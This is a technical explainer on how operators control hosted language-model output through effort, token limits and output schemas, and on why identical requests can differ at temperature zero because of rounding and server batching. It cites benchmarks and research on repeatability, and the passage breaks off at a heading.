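Lower effort could make answers more or less repeatable. A shorter chain of reasoning contains fewer random choices, so two runs have fewer chances to diverge. But longer reasoning may let the model catch a mistake and reach the same answer by different routes. An operator would have to measure answer agreement at each effort level on its own tasks.

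A lower effort setting can also reduce quality. Anthropic made medium the default effort in Claude Code, its coding product, after internal tests showed slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits on most tasks. Users soon reported that the product felt less intelligent.

An effort level also doesn't mean the same thing on every model. According to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, the model tends to think more per turn than Opus 5 at the same setting. Its default is `medium`, while Opus 5's was `high`, so an operator who never set the effort would get a different level after changing only the model's name. Anthropic recommends setting effort explicitly and testing the levels again after each change of model.

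The system prompt is a poor substitute for the effort setting. Claude Fable 5.1 usually followed an instruction such as "answer directly without deliberating", but in Anthropic's tests the same instruction didn't stop Fable 5.2 from thinking at medium effort or above. Lowering the effort on Opus 5 reduces thinking but doesn't reliably shorten the visible reply, so operators who want short answers still have to ask for them in the prompt.

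### Can a system prompt "improve determinism"?

Anthropic recommends prompting as the way to guide the model's behaviour. Google advises developers who want to "improve determinism" to write a system instruction with explicit rules for their use case.

If determinism means identical text, a rule in the system prompt can help at the points it covers. Suppose the kitchen shop tells the model to begin every refusal with "Sorry", and this raises the word's logit from 2 to 6 while the logits of the other two words stay the same. At temperature 1, the probability of "Sorry" rises from 67% to 99%, about as high as a temperature of 0.2 would make it without the rule. Gemini 3.6 Flash's default top-p of 0.95 would then discard the other two words, because the probability of "Sorry" alone exceeds 0.95. Without the rule, the two likeliest words add up to only 0.91, so the model could still choose any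 of the three.

But the rule fixes only one word of the refusal, and the rest can still vary. A lower temperature acts on every token, including those the operator never thought about. The operator could specify the whole reply, but ordinary software can return a stored message more reliably than a language model.

Operators used to be able to fix the opening of a model's reply by writing the first words themselves and having the model continue from there, a technique called prefill. Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 3.6 Flash now reject requests that use it. Anthropic and Google both suggest system prompt instructions as a replacement, though an instruction only makes the chosen opening more likely. Google also suggests output schemas where the purpose was to force a data format.

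Google's advice is more convincing if determinism means reaching the same decision each time. Suppose the shop's policy allows the return of "unused" goods, and a customer has opened a kettle but never boiled water in it. The model might approve the return in 60% of runs and decline it in 40%. At temperature zero, it would tend to approve the return, even if the shop had meant to decline such returns. With a rule that an opened box counts as used, the model would decline the return as the shop intended, provided it follows the rule.

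Google cites no test of its advice. A useful test would be to give Gemini 3.6 Flash a vague returns policy and then explicit rules, send it the same return requests fifty times with each, and compare how often the wording matches and how often the answer does. The test should include requests that the rules don't mention, since a customer may ask about something like a kettle that arrived already used.

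## What do token limits and output schemas control?

Current hosted models still accept a token limit and an output schema, and the provider's software enforces both. The limit caps the length of a reply, and the schema sets its format. The model still determines how long a reply would run without the limit and which values go in the fields.

### What happens at the limit

Software outside the model applies the token limit. It doesn't alter the model's scores for the next token, so the model begins the same kind of reply under a limit of 50 tokens as under one of 5,000. If the kitchen shop sets a low limit to get brief answers, a customer may instead get a long answer that breaks off at "We can accept the kettle within 30 days, provided that".

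The provider still reports a request as successful when the token limit cuts off the reply. According to Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback*, only the stop reason differs, with `end_turn` for a finished reply and `max_tokens` for one that reached the limit. OpenAI marks a truncated response as `incomplete` and gives the limit as the reason. If the shop's software checks only for errors, it will show the customer an unfinished reply.

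Truncation does more damage when a program reads the reply. JSON, a common text format for data, encloses named fields in braces, and most software cannot read an object without its closing brace. An agent's call to a tool can also break off partway, and Anthropic tells operators to repeat the request with a higher limit when this happens. For ordinary text, the operator can send the partial reply back and ask the model to continue, although the continuation may repeat or skip something.

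In *Length Value Model*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how much accuracy a model can lose when a token limit cuts off its answers. They gave Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, school-level arithmetic problems and marked every truncated answer wrong. When the limit held responses to about 200 tokens on average, the model got about 6% of the problems right. When they instead removed the limit and adjusted the token probabilities to favour shorter solutions, it got about 63% right at the same average length. The model could solve many of the problems briefly, but a limit alone didn't make it do so.

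### One limit for reasoning and answer

With the same token limit, a reasoning model can return a full answer on one run and nothing on the next. Reasoning counts towards the limit, and according to OpenAI it may take from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, depending on the problem.

Suppose the shop sets a limit of 1,000 tokens and a complete reply about the opened kettle takes 150. The amount of reasoning varies between runs because the model samples its reasoning too.

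| Run | Reasoning tokens | Tokens left for the reply | What the customer sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | 400 | The whole reply |
| B | 920 | 80 | About half the reply |
| C | 1,000, still unfinished | 0 | Nothing |

The shop pays for the reasoning in all three runs. Raising the limit to 2,000 tokens would leave room for the replies in A and B, and perhaps in C, but another customer's question might need 3,000 tokens of reasoning. OpenAI recommends reserving at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output at first, then adjusting the limit once the operator knows how many tokens its prompts use. Each response includes a count of reasoning tokens. Anthropic suggests starting at 64,000 tokens for Claude Opus 5 at its two highest effort levels.

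These figures far exceed the length of any help-desk reply. On a reasoning model, the limit works better for capping the cost of a response that runs too long than for keeping answers short.

### Moving a limit to another model

A token limit that works on one model may be too low for its successor, because models divide text into tokens differently. Anthropic introduced a new tokenizer, the software that divides the text, with Claude Opus 4.7. It uses up to about 35% more tokens for the same text than earlier models' tokenizer. Under a limit of 1,000 tokens, a reply that used to take 900 could now take 1,215 and break off after about 82% of the text. The increase depends on the content, so some replies would still fit and a quick test might miss the problem.

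A change in default behaviour can have the same effect. Claude Opus 4.8 answered without thinking unless the operator asked for it, while Opus 5 thinks by default. If an operator changes only the model's name, thinking may use up a limit meant for visible text. Models also have their own output limits. Opus 5 can produce at most 128,000 tokens in a response, and Google gives a maximum of about 64,000 for Gemini 3.6 Flash.

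### Ways to ask for a shorter reply

Operators who want a particular length mostly have to ask for it in the prompt, since lowering the effort setting isn't a reliable substitute. They may need to revise the request when they change models. Anthropic says, for example, that Claude Opus 5 writes longer visible replies by default than Opus 4.8. OpenAI's GPT-5 models have a verbosity setting (low, medium or high) that affects the level of detail but sets no hard limit. OpenAI has no setting for minimum length, so operators must also put that in the prompt.

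Example replies of the right length can help the model keep to that length. A stop sequence is stricter because it ends the reply wherever the string appears. OpenAI suggests "6." for ending a numbered list after five items. In a kitchen shop, the same string would also cut off a reply in the middle of a price such as "£16.99".

Operators can request a typical length in the prompt and set a token limit to cut off unusually long responses. One of OpenAI's examples asks GPT-5 for a summary of about 80 words and sets a limit of 120 tokens. But GPT-5 is a reasoning model, and its reasoning tokens count toward the limit. If it used even a few hundred, which OpenAI describes as the low end, it would reach the limit before starting the summary. An operator copying this example would need a much higher limit or very little reasoning.

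### How closely models keep to a requested length

Models are poor at writing to an exact length. *LIFEBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested 26 models on 360 tasks in English and Chinese, including answering questions, summarising documents and writing stories. Each task had ten target lengths, from 16 to 8,192 words (characters in Chinese). Each target was given in turn as an exact length, a maximum and a minimum, making 10,800 requests per model.

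The benchmark calculates the deviation as d = (actual length − requested length) / requested length. When a prompt requests an exact length, a reply that is too long scores 100 × exp(−2d), and one that is too short scores 100 × exp(5d). If the request is for 100 words, a 120-word reply scores 67 and an 80-word reply scores 37. The researchers penalised short replies more heavily because a reader can delete extra text.

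When asked for an exact word count, 23 of the 26 models had average scores below 60. OpenAI's o3-mini did best, scoring 75.4 with an average deviation of 13%. "At most" requests were much easier because any sufficiently short reply passes, and 19 models scored above 90 on them. Long targets were the hardest. At 4,096 words and above, no model consistently scored more than 40, and at 8,192 words models stopped early, refused or otherwise avoided the task in more than 10% of cases on average.

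Models miss length targets partly because they don't accurately track how much they have written. When the researchers asked models for the word counts of their own replies, the counts tended to be too low for replies that had exceeded a short target and too high for those that had fallen short of a long one. GLM-4-9B-Chat reported the requested number even when its reply had a different length. Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes drafted a reply in its reasoning, counted the words and revised it, which helped with short targets but not with long ones.

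*Length Value Model* adapted the benchmark to count tokens instead of words, with targets from 32 to 1,024, and newer models also did badly on this version.

| Model | Average deviation, exact length | Score, exact length | Score, at most | Score, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 135% | 37.4 | 65.4 | 98.9 |
| GPT-5.4, thinking | 131% | 47.8 | 72.7 | 98.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 66% | 35.5 | 51.5 | 100.0 |
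| Claude Opus 4.6, thinking | 87% | 53.2 | 67.4 | 100.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91% | 49.3 | 70.7 | 100.0 |

These models mainly wrote too much, as their high scores for "at least" and lower scores for "at most" show. With thinking, Opus 4.6 had a higher score but also a larger average deviation, perhaps because a few very long replies raised the average. The results aren't comparable with the 2025 scores. They probably understate how well the models follow ordinary length requests, because people ask for words or sentences, and a model has little reason to have learned how many tokens its own text takes up.

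Making several attempts can bring a reply closer to the target length. Qwen2.5-7B scored 30.9 on exact token lengths with one attempt, and 58.1 when Zhang and colleagues generated eight replies and kept the best. A method that revised the reply over eight rounds scored 71.3. Adding a second model that predicted the remaining length and guided each token choice raised this to 83.6, but an operator can't add one to a hosted service's sampling software. For a hosted model, the practical option is to count the words in each reply and try again if the count is too far off, which means sending more requests.

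### How a schema constrains the text

Providers can enforce the form of a reply much more exactly than its length. An output schema lists the fields a reply must contain and the type of each field's value. The kitchen shop's schema might require a `decision`, either "approve" or "decline", and a `refund`, which must be a number.

OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) explains how the company enforces a schema through constrained decoding. Before generation starts, software converts the schema into a grammar, a set of rules for which text is valid. Before each token, the software works out which tokens the grammar allows next. For example, an opening brace is valid at the start of an object but not in the middle of a field's name. The software masks the invalid tokens, which reduces their probability to zero, and picks from the rest.

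To see how masking affects a decision, suppose the model has reached the `decision` field and each possible value is a single token.

| Token | Probability before masking | Probability after masking |
|---|---|---|
| "refuse" | 0.40 | 0 |
| "approve" | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| "decline" | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| All others | 0.10 | 0 |

As with top-p, software scales up the remaining probabilities, dividing them by their total of 0.50. Before masking, the model had a 60% chance of turning the return down, in one word or the other. Afterwards, it has a 60% chance of approving it. The reply is now certain to fit the schema, but the shop's choice of words has changed the more likely decision from refusal to approval. Naming the two permitted values in the prompt would reduce this risk, because the model would be more likely to express a refusal as "decline".

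In OpenAI's tests on complex schemas, GPT-4o matched the schema 93% of the time with training alone and 100% of the time with constrained decoding, which masks tokens that would break the schema.

### What the guarantee covers

A schema guarantees that a completed reply has the right fields and types, with some exceptions. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* lists two that also apply to OpenAI's models: a refusal on safety grounds may not fit the schema, and a reply that reaches the token limit may be incomplete. Claude can also change the capitalisation of a permitted value, returning "Store Credit" where the schema has "Store credit", with no error or special stop reason, so the shop's software should ignore case when it compares values.

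Providers enforce different parts of a schema. OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* lets a schema set a minimum and maximum for a number or for the length of a list. If the shop caps refunds at £50, OpenAI's software can rule out a higher number. Anthropic's interface returns an error if the schema contains such a cap. Most of Anthropic's programming libraries avoid the error by moving the cap into the field's description, where it becomes an instruction to the model, and some also check the finished reply against the original schema.

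A schema can change the model's input as well as its choice of tokens. When a schema is switched on, Anthropic automatically adds a system prompt that explains the expected format.

Output that fits the schema can still contain wrong values. A refund of £45 fits whether the customer paid £45 or £30. OpenAI warns that a model may invent values when the input is unrelated to the schema, because it will still try to fill in the fields. If a customer writes only "thanks" and the schema requires a decision, the model will return one anyway. The shop could add a "no request" value and explain in the prompt when to use it.

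Enforcing an output schema occasionally causes a failure. In a comment quoted by the software developer Willison, Ted Sanders of OpenAI said that a confused model can get stuck producing valid output without ever closing the object. The model then continues until it reaches the token limit, and the operator pays for all of the output.

A schema removes variation between runs in the form of the reply, but not in the decision. If the shop's reply contained only the `decision` field, runs that reached the same decision would return almost identical text, so text agreement would be close to answer agreement. But with the probabilities in the table, the help desk would still approve the return in 60% of runs and decline it in 40%.

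### Do schemas make answers worse?

Researchers disagree about whether constrained decoding lowers answer quality. Some studies since 2024 have reported large losses on reasoning tasks, but critics attribute these losses to giving the constrained and unconstrained models different prompts.

In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) found that an output schema can make small models less accurate. Three models with fewer than 2 billion parameters each attempted 1,000 short problems in arithmetic, logic and similar tasks. When the prompt asked for JSON but no schema was enforced, 61.5% of replies fitted the schema and 19.7% contained the right answer. With an enforced schema that allowed only the answer, every reply fitted but only 11.0% were right. The share of replies that were both correct and usable fell only from 12.0% to 11.0%, because many of the correct answers given without enforcement came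 in broken JSON. One of the three models, SmolLM2, became more accurate with the schema.

The drop was bigger on a calendar task, in which Qwen2.5-1.5B had to turn 200 meeting requests into calendar entries. All its replies fitted the schema whether or not the software enforced it, but accuracy fell from 91.5% to 48.0% with enforcement. In one case, a request for a 30-minute meeting became a valid 180-minute entry, which a calendar would have accepted.

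In *Constrained Decoding*, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) argue that masking doesn't cause such losses. Their proof uses the same arithmetic as the shop's table. Masking divides the probability of each allowed token by a number no greater than 1, so the probability of a correct answer that fits the schema can't fall. The proof assumes that the prompt and the model's reasoning stay the same. It also counts a correct answer in the wrong form as an error, such as "refuse" where the schema requires "decline". A program that can't read "refuse" would also treat it as an error, but a person would not.

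Their experiments on open models of up to 32 billion parameters support the argument. In one, six models reasoned freely about a puzzle that required joining the last letters of several names, and a second model then extracted the answer. With the same prompts and reasoning, constraining the extracted answer raised accuracy by about 3 to 6 percentage points for every model. Putting the reasoning inside the JSON had mixed effects. Compared with reasoning freely first, it lowered Qwen3.5-9B's score from 90% to 77% but raised Qwen3-8B's from 72% to 78%.

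The proof also casts doubt on the idea that masking caused Ray's calendar result. If the model's unconstrained replies already fitted the schema, a mask that allowed those replies should have changed very little. A different prompt, a stricter order or spacing of the fields, or a fault in the decoding software could explain the drop. In 102 of the 104 wrong entries, only the duration was wrong, which looks more like a problem with one field than a general loss of reasoning ability.

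Ray's arithmetic result is easier to reconcile with the proof. A schema that permits only an answer leaves the model no room to write out its steps, which it can still do if it is only asked for JSON. Ray recommends letting the model reason freely and applying the schema only to the final answer. Hosted reasoning models can work this way because they reason before the visible reply, so they may lose less than the small models did. Neither study tested the leading hosted models.

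When a model doesn't reason before answering, the order of the output fields matters. If `decision` comes before `reason`, the model chooses and then justifies its choice. OpenAI's models fill in fields in the order of the schema, but Claude writes required fields before optional ones. If the schema lists an optional `reason` before a required `decision`, Claude will still write the decision first.

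## Why can identical requests get different answers at temperature zero?

Temperature zero removes random sampling, but the model's logits can still differ slightly between identical requests. The server rounds numbers as it calculates, and how the rounding errors add up depends partly on how many other requests it is processing at the time. Most of these differences don't affect the reply, but occasionally one changes which of two almost equally likely tokens ranks first, and the reply continues from a different word.

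### Rounding and the order of a sum

Computers store most numbers with a fixed number of significant digits and round the result of every addition. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and has to add 1000, 4, 4 and 4. If it works from left to right, it rounds 1004 to 1000 after adding the first 4, and the same happens with the other two, so the total is 1000. If it adds the numbers in pairs, 1000 + 4 again rounds to 1000, but 4 + 4 gives 8, and their sum, 1008, rounds to 1010. The exact total is 1012.

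Language models often run in BF16, a 16-bit number format with two to three decimal digits of precision. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in BF16 produces either 1 or about 1.008, depending on the order. In FP32, a 32-bit format, both orders give the same total for these numbers, but order can change other sums. It can also change sums in even more precise formats. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, describes adding the same eight numbers in Python in 10,000 random orders and getting 102 different totals.

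### How server load changes the order

Hosted models run on GPUs or similar chips, which have many cores that calculate in parallel. To keep the cores busy, the server groups requests from different customers into a batch and computes the next token for all of them together. The arithmetic routines, called kernels, divide the work among the cores in whatever way is fastest for that batch size.

*CORUN* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a routine that adds four numbers for each request on a chip with two cores. With only one request, each core adds two of the numbers, and the routine then combines the two results. With four requests, there is enough work for each core to take whole requests and add their numbers from left to right. If the kitchen shop's request involved the numbers 1000, 4, 4 and 4, and the result of each addition were rounded to three significant digits,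 its total would be 1010 on a quiet server and 1000 on a busy one.

A routine is batch-invariant if it gives a request exactly the same result whatever else is in the batch. Multiplying matrices is a large part of a model's work, and most of the fastest routines for it aren't batch-invariant, so a request's result can change with the server's load. Users can't see or control that load, so the changes look random to them, even though the server would repeat every step exactly if it received the same set of requests again.

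The wording of other customers' requests normally does not affect the result. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) explain in *LLM-42* that requests in a batch influence one another only through how the server organises the calculation. An exception is a compressed 8-bit format in which the server sets a common scale from the numbers of the whole batch (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026, *DETENT*).

Caching can also change the order of addition. Many servers store their calculations for the beginning of a prompt, such as a system prompt that many conversations share, and reuse them for later requests. The server then has fewer new tokens to process at once and may group its additions differently. In *Same Request, Different Answer*, Patodiya (2026) tested this on 80 multi-step agent tasks, sending requests one at a time so that batch size couldn't affect the results. Turning the cache on changed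 what the agent did in 36% of the tasks when the model's weights were in a 16-bit format, and in 75% when they were compressed to four bits. An operator can therefore send the same request twice and get different text because the server had the prompt in its cache only the second time.

### Is it the order in which the cores finish?

An older explanation is that the timing of the GPU's cores varies. If every core adds its result to a shared total as soon as it finishes, the order of addition depends on which cores finish first, and that can change between runs on the same input. Yuan and colleagues still gave this explanation in 2025, attributing the order to the scheduling of parallel threads.

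Thinking Machines Lab argues that the timing of GPU cores is usually not the cause in text generation. Some GPU routines combine the cores' results in whatever order they finish, but those that generate text normally use a fixed order, which barely slows them. In one of the lab's tests, multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU gave bit-for-bit identical results, even though many cores were working in parallel. In another, multiplying only the first row of one matrix by the second matrix gave a different result from the first row of the full product, because the batch size had changed.

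Patodiya's experiment supports this account. With the cache off and requests sent one at a time, none of 800 repeated runs differed. If the order in which the cores finished had affected the text, some runs should have differed.

Output can also vary when a model handles one request at a time. In *BlockLock*, Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026) sent single prompts to an open model on an Nvidia H100 GPU and still got more than one text. The variation disappeared when they turned off the routine in Nvidia's cuDNN software library that computes attention, the part of the model that combines information from earlier tokens. *Recency Is the Wrong Axis* (2026) traced a similar problem on Nvidia's GH200 to the same library. A repeated run matched exactly at only 30% of token positions with the routine on, and at all of them with it off. Neither study established what the routine does differently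 from run to run, so the older explanation may be right in this case. Developers who run their own model should check that a single request repeats exactly before they look for effects of load.

### From a rounding error to a different reply

Suppose the help desk's reply about the opened kettle has reached "you", and the two most likely next tokens are "can", with a logit of 12.5, and "cannot", with 12.4375. On a busier server, rounding might swap the two values. At temperature 1, the swap would lower the chance of "can" only from 52% to 48%. At temperature zero, the software always picks the token with the higher logit, so the reply would change from approval to refusal.

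Small numerical differences usually don't change which token the model picks. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, measured the gap between the two highest logits at 2.6 million positions in text from three small open models. The median gap was between 4 and 19, depending on the model, but the gap was below 0.1 at about 1% of positions and below 0.001 at about one in 10,000. Moving a model to a different type of GPU changed the gap by a median of 0.063, which is too little to change the token at a typical position but enough to swap the top two tokens at some positions where the gap is very small.

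Qi and colleagues observed one such reversal in the run on the H100. At the 280th token, a logit changed from 24.625 to 24.5, and a different token ranked first. BF16 can't represent any number between those two values, so a single rounding step changed the text.

As with random sampling, small chances add up over a long reply. If the chance of a reversal is one in 1,000 at each token, a 500-token reply changes 39% of the time (1 − 0.999^500), and a reply with 10,000 tokens of reasoning almost always changes. Cooper and colleagues used a similar formula to predict how often the same problem would produce different text on different GPUs. The median prediction was 1.5 times the measured rate, which is close given that measured rates ranged from 0.08% to 100%.

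Once two replies to the same request differ by a token, they rarely match again. Gond and colleagues generated 512 tokens for each of 350 requests, first one request at a time and then in changing batches. The two versions typically shared their first few hundred tokens, but after diverging, most had almost no further stretches of matching tokens.

### What the experiments found

In the best-known demonstration, Thinking Machines Lab gave the open model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and generated 1,000 tokens each time. The 1,000 replies included 80 different texts, and the most common appeared 78 times, so two replies picked at random would match less than 8% of the time.

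All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the words "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". At the 103rd token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City", which is also correct. The 992 must have diverged later, because no complete reply appeared more than 78 times. When the company switched to batch-invariant routines, all 1,000 replies were the same. Only the routines changed, so this is strong evidence that they caused the differences, though a test of one prompt can't show how common the problem is.

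Xin and colleagues measured how often server load changes a model's final answer as well as its wording. They gave two open models 1,319 school-level maths problems on SGLang, a widely used program for serving models, with greedy decoding and standard settings. They ran the set three times, once with eight requests in progress at a time, once with 64, and once with all the problems submitted together.

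| Model | Problems whose text changed with load | Problems whose answer changed with load |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 790 (60%) | 33 (2.5%) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 484 (37%) | 16 (1.2%) |

Qwen's accuracy stayed between 93.7% and 94.0% at all three loads, so the changed answers did not show up in the average score. The problems are easy for these models and have short solutions. Answers would probably change more often on harder problems, where a model has more close choices to make.

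Yuan and colleagues found much larger effects with reasoning models. They tested four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with greedy decoding in 12 configurations, combining two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32 requests. The two figures below are standard deviations across those configurations, measured in BF16 on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, an American school mathematics contest. The difference between the best and worst configurations was therefore larger than these figures.

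| Model | Reasoning model | Variation in accuracy (percentage points) | Variation in length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Yes | 9.15 | 9,190 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Yes | 4.60 | 9,349 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | No | 1.71 | 211 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | No | 1.92 | 119 |

With only 30 problems, one answer changing from right to wrong lowers accuracy by 3.3 points. On a set of 500 problems, the first model's accuracy varied by only about 1 point, even though more than 90% of the problems produced different text in at least two configurations. In FP32, only 2.2% did. Reasoning models write far more tokens, and Yuan and colleagues also found that their two most likely tokens are often nearly tied. Operators pay for reasoning tokens, so the variation in length also makes the cost of a request unpredictable, even on a model that accepts temperature zero.

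Hardware accounts for part of this variation. Cooper and colleagues compared three types of Nvidia GPU, using greedy decoding in BF16. Depending on the model and test, the text differed between at least two GPU types for 31% to 100% of problems. On a single GPU type, where only batch composition changed, up to 25% of repeated runs differed. A provider that moves requests between GPU types could therefore see more variation than one that uses a single type.

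Some differences that look like hardware noise come from changes in the prompt. The chat template of Llama 3.2, one of the models Cooper and colleagues tested, inserts the current date into the system prompt. When an experiment ran past midnight, the model received different input for the same request, and the outputs for up to 38% of prompts differed when they would otherwise have matched. The researchers had to hold the date constant to measure the effect of the GPUs. An operator whose system prompt includes the date or time can also mistake the resulting differences for hardware noise.

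### Making the server repeatable

The simplest remedy is to process one request at a time, but this wastes most of a GPU's capacity. Another is to use higher precision by running the model entirely in FP32, which roughly doubles the memory and time it needs. Yuan and colleagues reduced the memory use with LayerCast, which stores the weights in 16 bits and converts them to 32 bits for each calculation. Fewer than 3.4% of problems then produced different text. Higher precision can't guarantee identical text, however. Cooper and colleagues found that making rounding errors ten times smaller only makes reversals about ten times rarer, because some logits are always close enough for even the smaller errors to change their order.

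Batch-invariant routines guarantee that batch size doesn't change the result. They add numbers in the same order for every batch size, even where a different order would be faster. Thinking Machines Lab timed its version on an 8-billion-parameter model answering 1,000 requests of about 100 tokens each. The normal software took 26 seconds, the first batch-invariant version took 55, and a batch-invariant version with a better attention routine took 42.

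SGLang and vLLM, another widely used serving program, have since added modes based on this method. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* reports a test in which prompts that shared a long opening produced up to 18 different outputs in 50 trials. With the deterministic mode on, they produced only one. The mode was 34% slower on average, and its developers recommend it mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

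These modes also slow down customers who don't need them. Gond and colleagues ran a batch of 11 requests in SGLang at 931 tokens per second in normal mode. The rate fell to 415 when one request needed repeatable output, because the whole batch then had to use the slower routines.

Their alternative, LLM-42, generates text at full speed and then checks it. Suppose the server has written 64 tokens. It recalculates them in one pass, always using the same batch shape and therefore the same order of addition. This is quick because the tokens are already known, so the server can process them in parallel. If every token matches, the server sends them to the customer. If the 40th is the first to differ, the server keeps the first 39, replaces the 40th with the recalculated token and starts writing again from there.

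The operator would request exact repetition with a setting on each request. In the test with 11 requests, the rate fell only to 911 tokens per second. In a separate trial, more than half of the requests passed every check. The overhead rises with the share of traffic that needs checking, so the method suits a service where most customers don't care about exact repetition.

Zhao and colleagues fix the batch size instead. Their system, CoRun, processes each prompt on its own, then generates replies in a batch of 256, filling empty places with dummy tokens. This works because most fast routines treat every place in the batch alike, provided the batch size stays the same. CoRun processed 15% to 324% more tokens per second than vLLM's batch-invariant mode. The dummy tokens waste work when few requests are active, so CoRun would suit large test runs better than services with few simultaneous users.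 With only one request, it became slower than the batch-invariant mode once the batch had more than 64 places. Qi and colleagues' system, BlockLock, reduces this waste by using smaller fixed batches. In batches of four, it took 5% to 7% longer than standard vLLM.

Xin and colleagues found that many fast routines are already batch-invariant. The variation arises when the serving software chooses a routine for each batch or decides how many pieces to split a sum into. Their system, Detent, finds the few values that determine these choices and, before the service starts, fixes them at whichever settings are fastest for the expected traffic.

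| Method | Tested by | Reported speed | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch-invariant routines | Thinking Machines Lab | 42 seconds instead of 26 | Slows every request |
| Check and rewrite (LLM-42) | Gond and colleagues | 2% fewer tokens per second with one request in 11 checked | Cost grows with the share of requests checked |
| Fixed batch size (CoRun) | Zhao and colleagues | 15% to 324% more tokens per second than vLLM's batch-invariant mode | Wasteful when few requests are active |
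| Fixed choice of routine (Detent) | Xin and colleagues | 1.04 to 1.17 times the normal time per token | Needs tuning for the expected traffic |

The studies used different models, hardware and workloads, so only comparisons within one study are reliable. In the tests by Xin and colleagues, the existing deterministic modes of SGLang and vLLM took 1.67 to 10.3 times the normal time per token. The highest figures come from servers that received requests faster than these modes could answer them. When the researchers repeated two tests with a load that each system could handle, the existing modes still took 2.0 to 2.3 times as long as Detent. Detent also responded faster than their version of LLM-42, even when LLM-42 had to check only 2% of requests. But settings tuned for one kind of traffic could take up to 4.17 times as long on another.

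Detent's extra speed doesn't appear to reduce accuracy. On the maths problems, it scored within about half a percentage point of SGLang's deterministic mode.

### Do any hosted models offer this?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't advertise a batch-invariant mode for their hosted models. In *Randomness in large language models*, Vilhuber (2026) concludes that researchers generally can't reproduce outputs exactly through commercial APIs, because rounding and unannounced model updates can still change the outputs even where they can set the temperature to zero.

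The Chinese company DeepSeek comes closest to guaranteeing identical answers. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company built batch-invariant routines for both training and running its model, and says they reduce speed only minimally. The stated aim is to make training reproducible and to keep the model's calculations identical between training and use. That isn't a promise that API customers will get the same text twice.

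Cost is the most likely reason providers haven't gone further. In January 2026, Gond and colleagues suggested that slower performance might explain why operators of large services used deterministic modes only for debugging and verification. Detent's later results weaken that argument, but even a 4% to 17% slowdown is expensive across a large service, and most customers wouldn't notice the benefit.

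Most of these methods guarantee identical text only on the same type of GPU, with the same software and the same division of the model among GPUs. Cooper and colleagues designed routines that give identical results on three types of Nvidia GPU, but these cover only the model's matrix multiplications, and one of their test problems still produced different text. Besides controlling the batch, a provider that wanted to guarantee repeatable text would have to send repeated requests to matching hardware or rebuild more of its software.

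Repeatable output doesn't require temperature zero. Xin and colleagues had models solve 512 maths problems at temperature 1 with fixed seeds, then repeated the runs with different batches and cache contents. Every solution was identical across runs. A provider could therefore offer repeatable text on a model that no longer accepts temperature, but it would have to bring back the seed setting and keep the order of addition fixed.

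For now, operators who need identical text have to run an open model themselves. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* describes how to turn on batch-invariant mode with a single setting when the server starts. The kitchen shop could use this mode to test changes to its system prompt. If the same question then got a different reply, and nothing else in the input had changed, the shop would know that its edit was responsible.

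## How much do repeated identical requests vary?

Hosted models rarely repeat a long reply word for word, but they usually reach the same answer. The share of questions on which a model changed its answer at least once varied widely between published tests. It was less than 1% in one test of emergency triage and 93% for one model in a test of college mathematics. Much of this evidence comes from models that still accepted a temperature of zero, though a few tests cover newer models at their default settings.

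### Wording and answers at temperature zero

In 2024, Atil and colleagues gave five models eight sets of multiple-choice questions, ten times each, with temperature at zero, top-p at 1 and a fixed seed. They measured variation in the answers separately from variation in the wording. Later studies followed their approach. The table shows GPT-4o's results on six of the sets, with a few example questions in each prompt.

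| Questions | Answer agreement | Text agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Logical deduction | 99.6% | 36.8% |
| Public relations | 92.7% | 37.3% |
| European history | 81.2% | 9.1% |
| Professional accounting | 66.7% | 4.6% |
| Geometric shapes | 63.2% | 0% |
| College mathematics | 50.0% | 0% |

Of the 100 questions in the mathematics set, GPT-4o answered 44 correctly in all ten runs, 44 in only some runs and 12 in none. On six of those 12, it gave the same wrong answer every time. GPT-3.5 Turbo was far more consistent on the full set, with an answer agreement of 89%, but its median score was only 38%, compared with 69% for GPT-4o. Mixtral-8x7B, an open model, gave the same answer in all ten runs on only seven questions.

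Nicholson (2026), in *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, gave GPT-4o mini and a locally run Llama 3.1 8B short requests, such as one for advice on starting a vegetable garden, repeated each request 20 or 30 times, and counted the distinct texts. At temperature zero, the number of distinct texts divided by the number of runs was 0.24 for GPT-4o mini and 0.09 for Llama. At temperature 0.7, it was 0.99 for both, so almost every run produced a new text.

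Nicholson takes the figure of 0.24 to mean that GPT-4o mini produces different output about a quarter of the time, but the measure ignores how often each text appears. If 20 runs produce five distinct texts, two runs picked at random differ 37% of the time when one text appears 16 times and the other four appear once each, and 84% of the time when each text appears four times.

The Llama result at 0.7 also suggests a problem with the seed. Nicholson fixed the seed and processed one request at a time, so the text should have repeated if every request had used the same random draws. The software probably set the seed once instead of resetting it before each request.

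### A test at default settings

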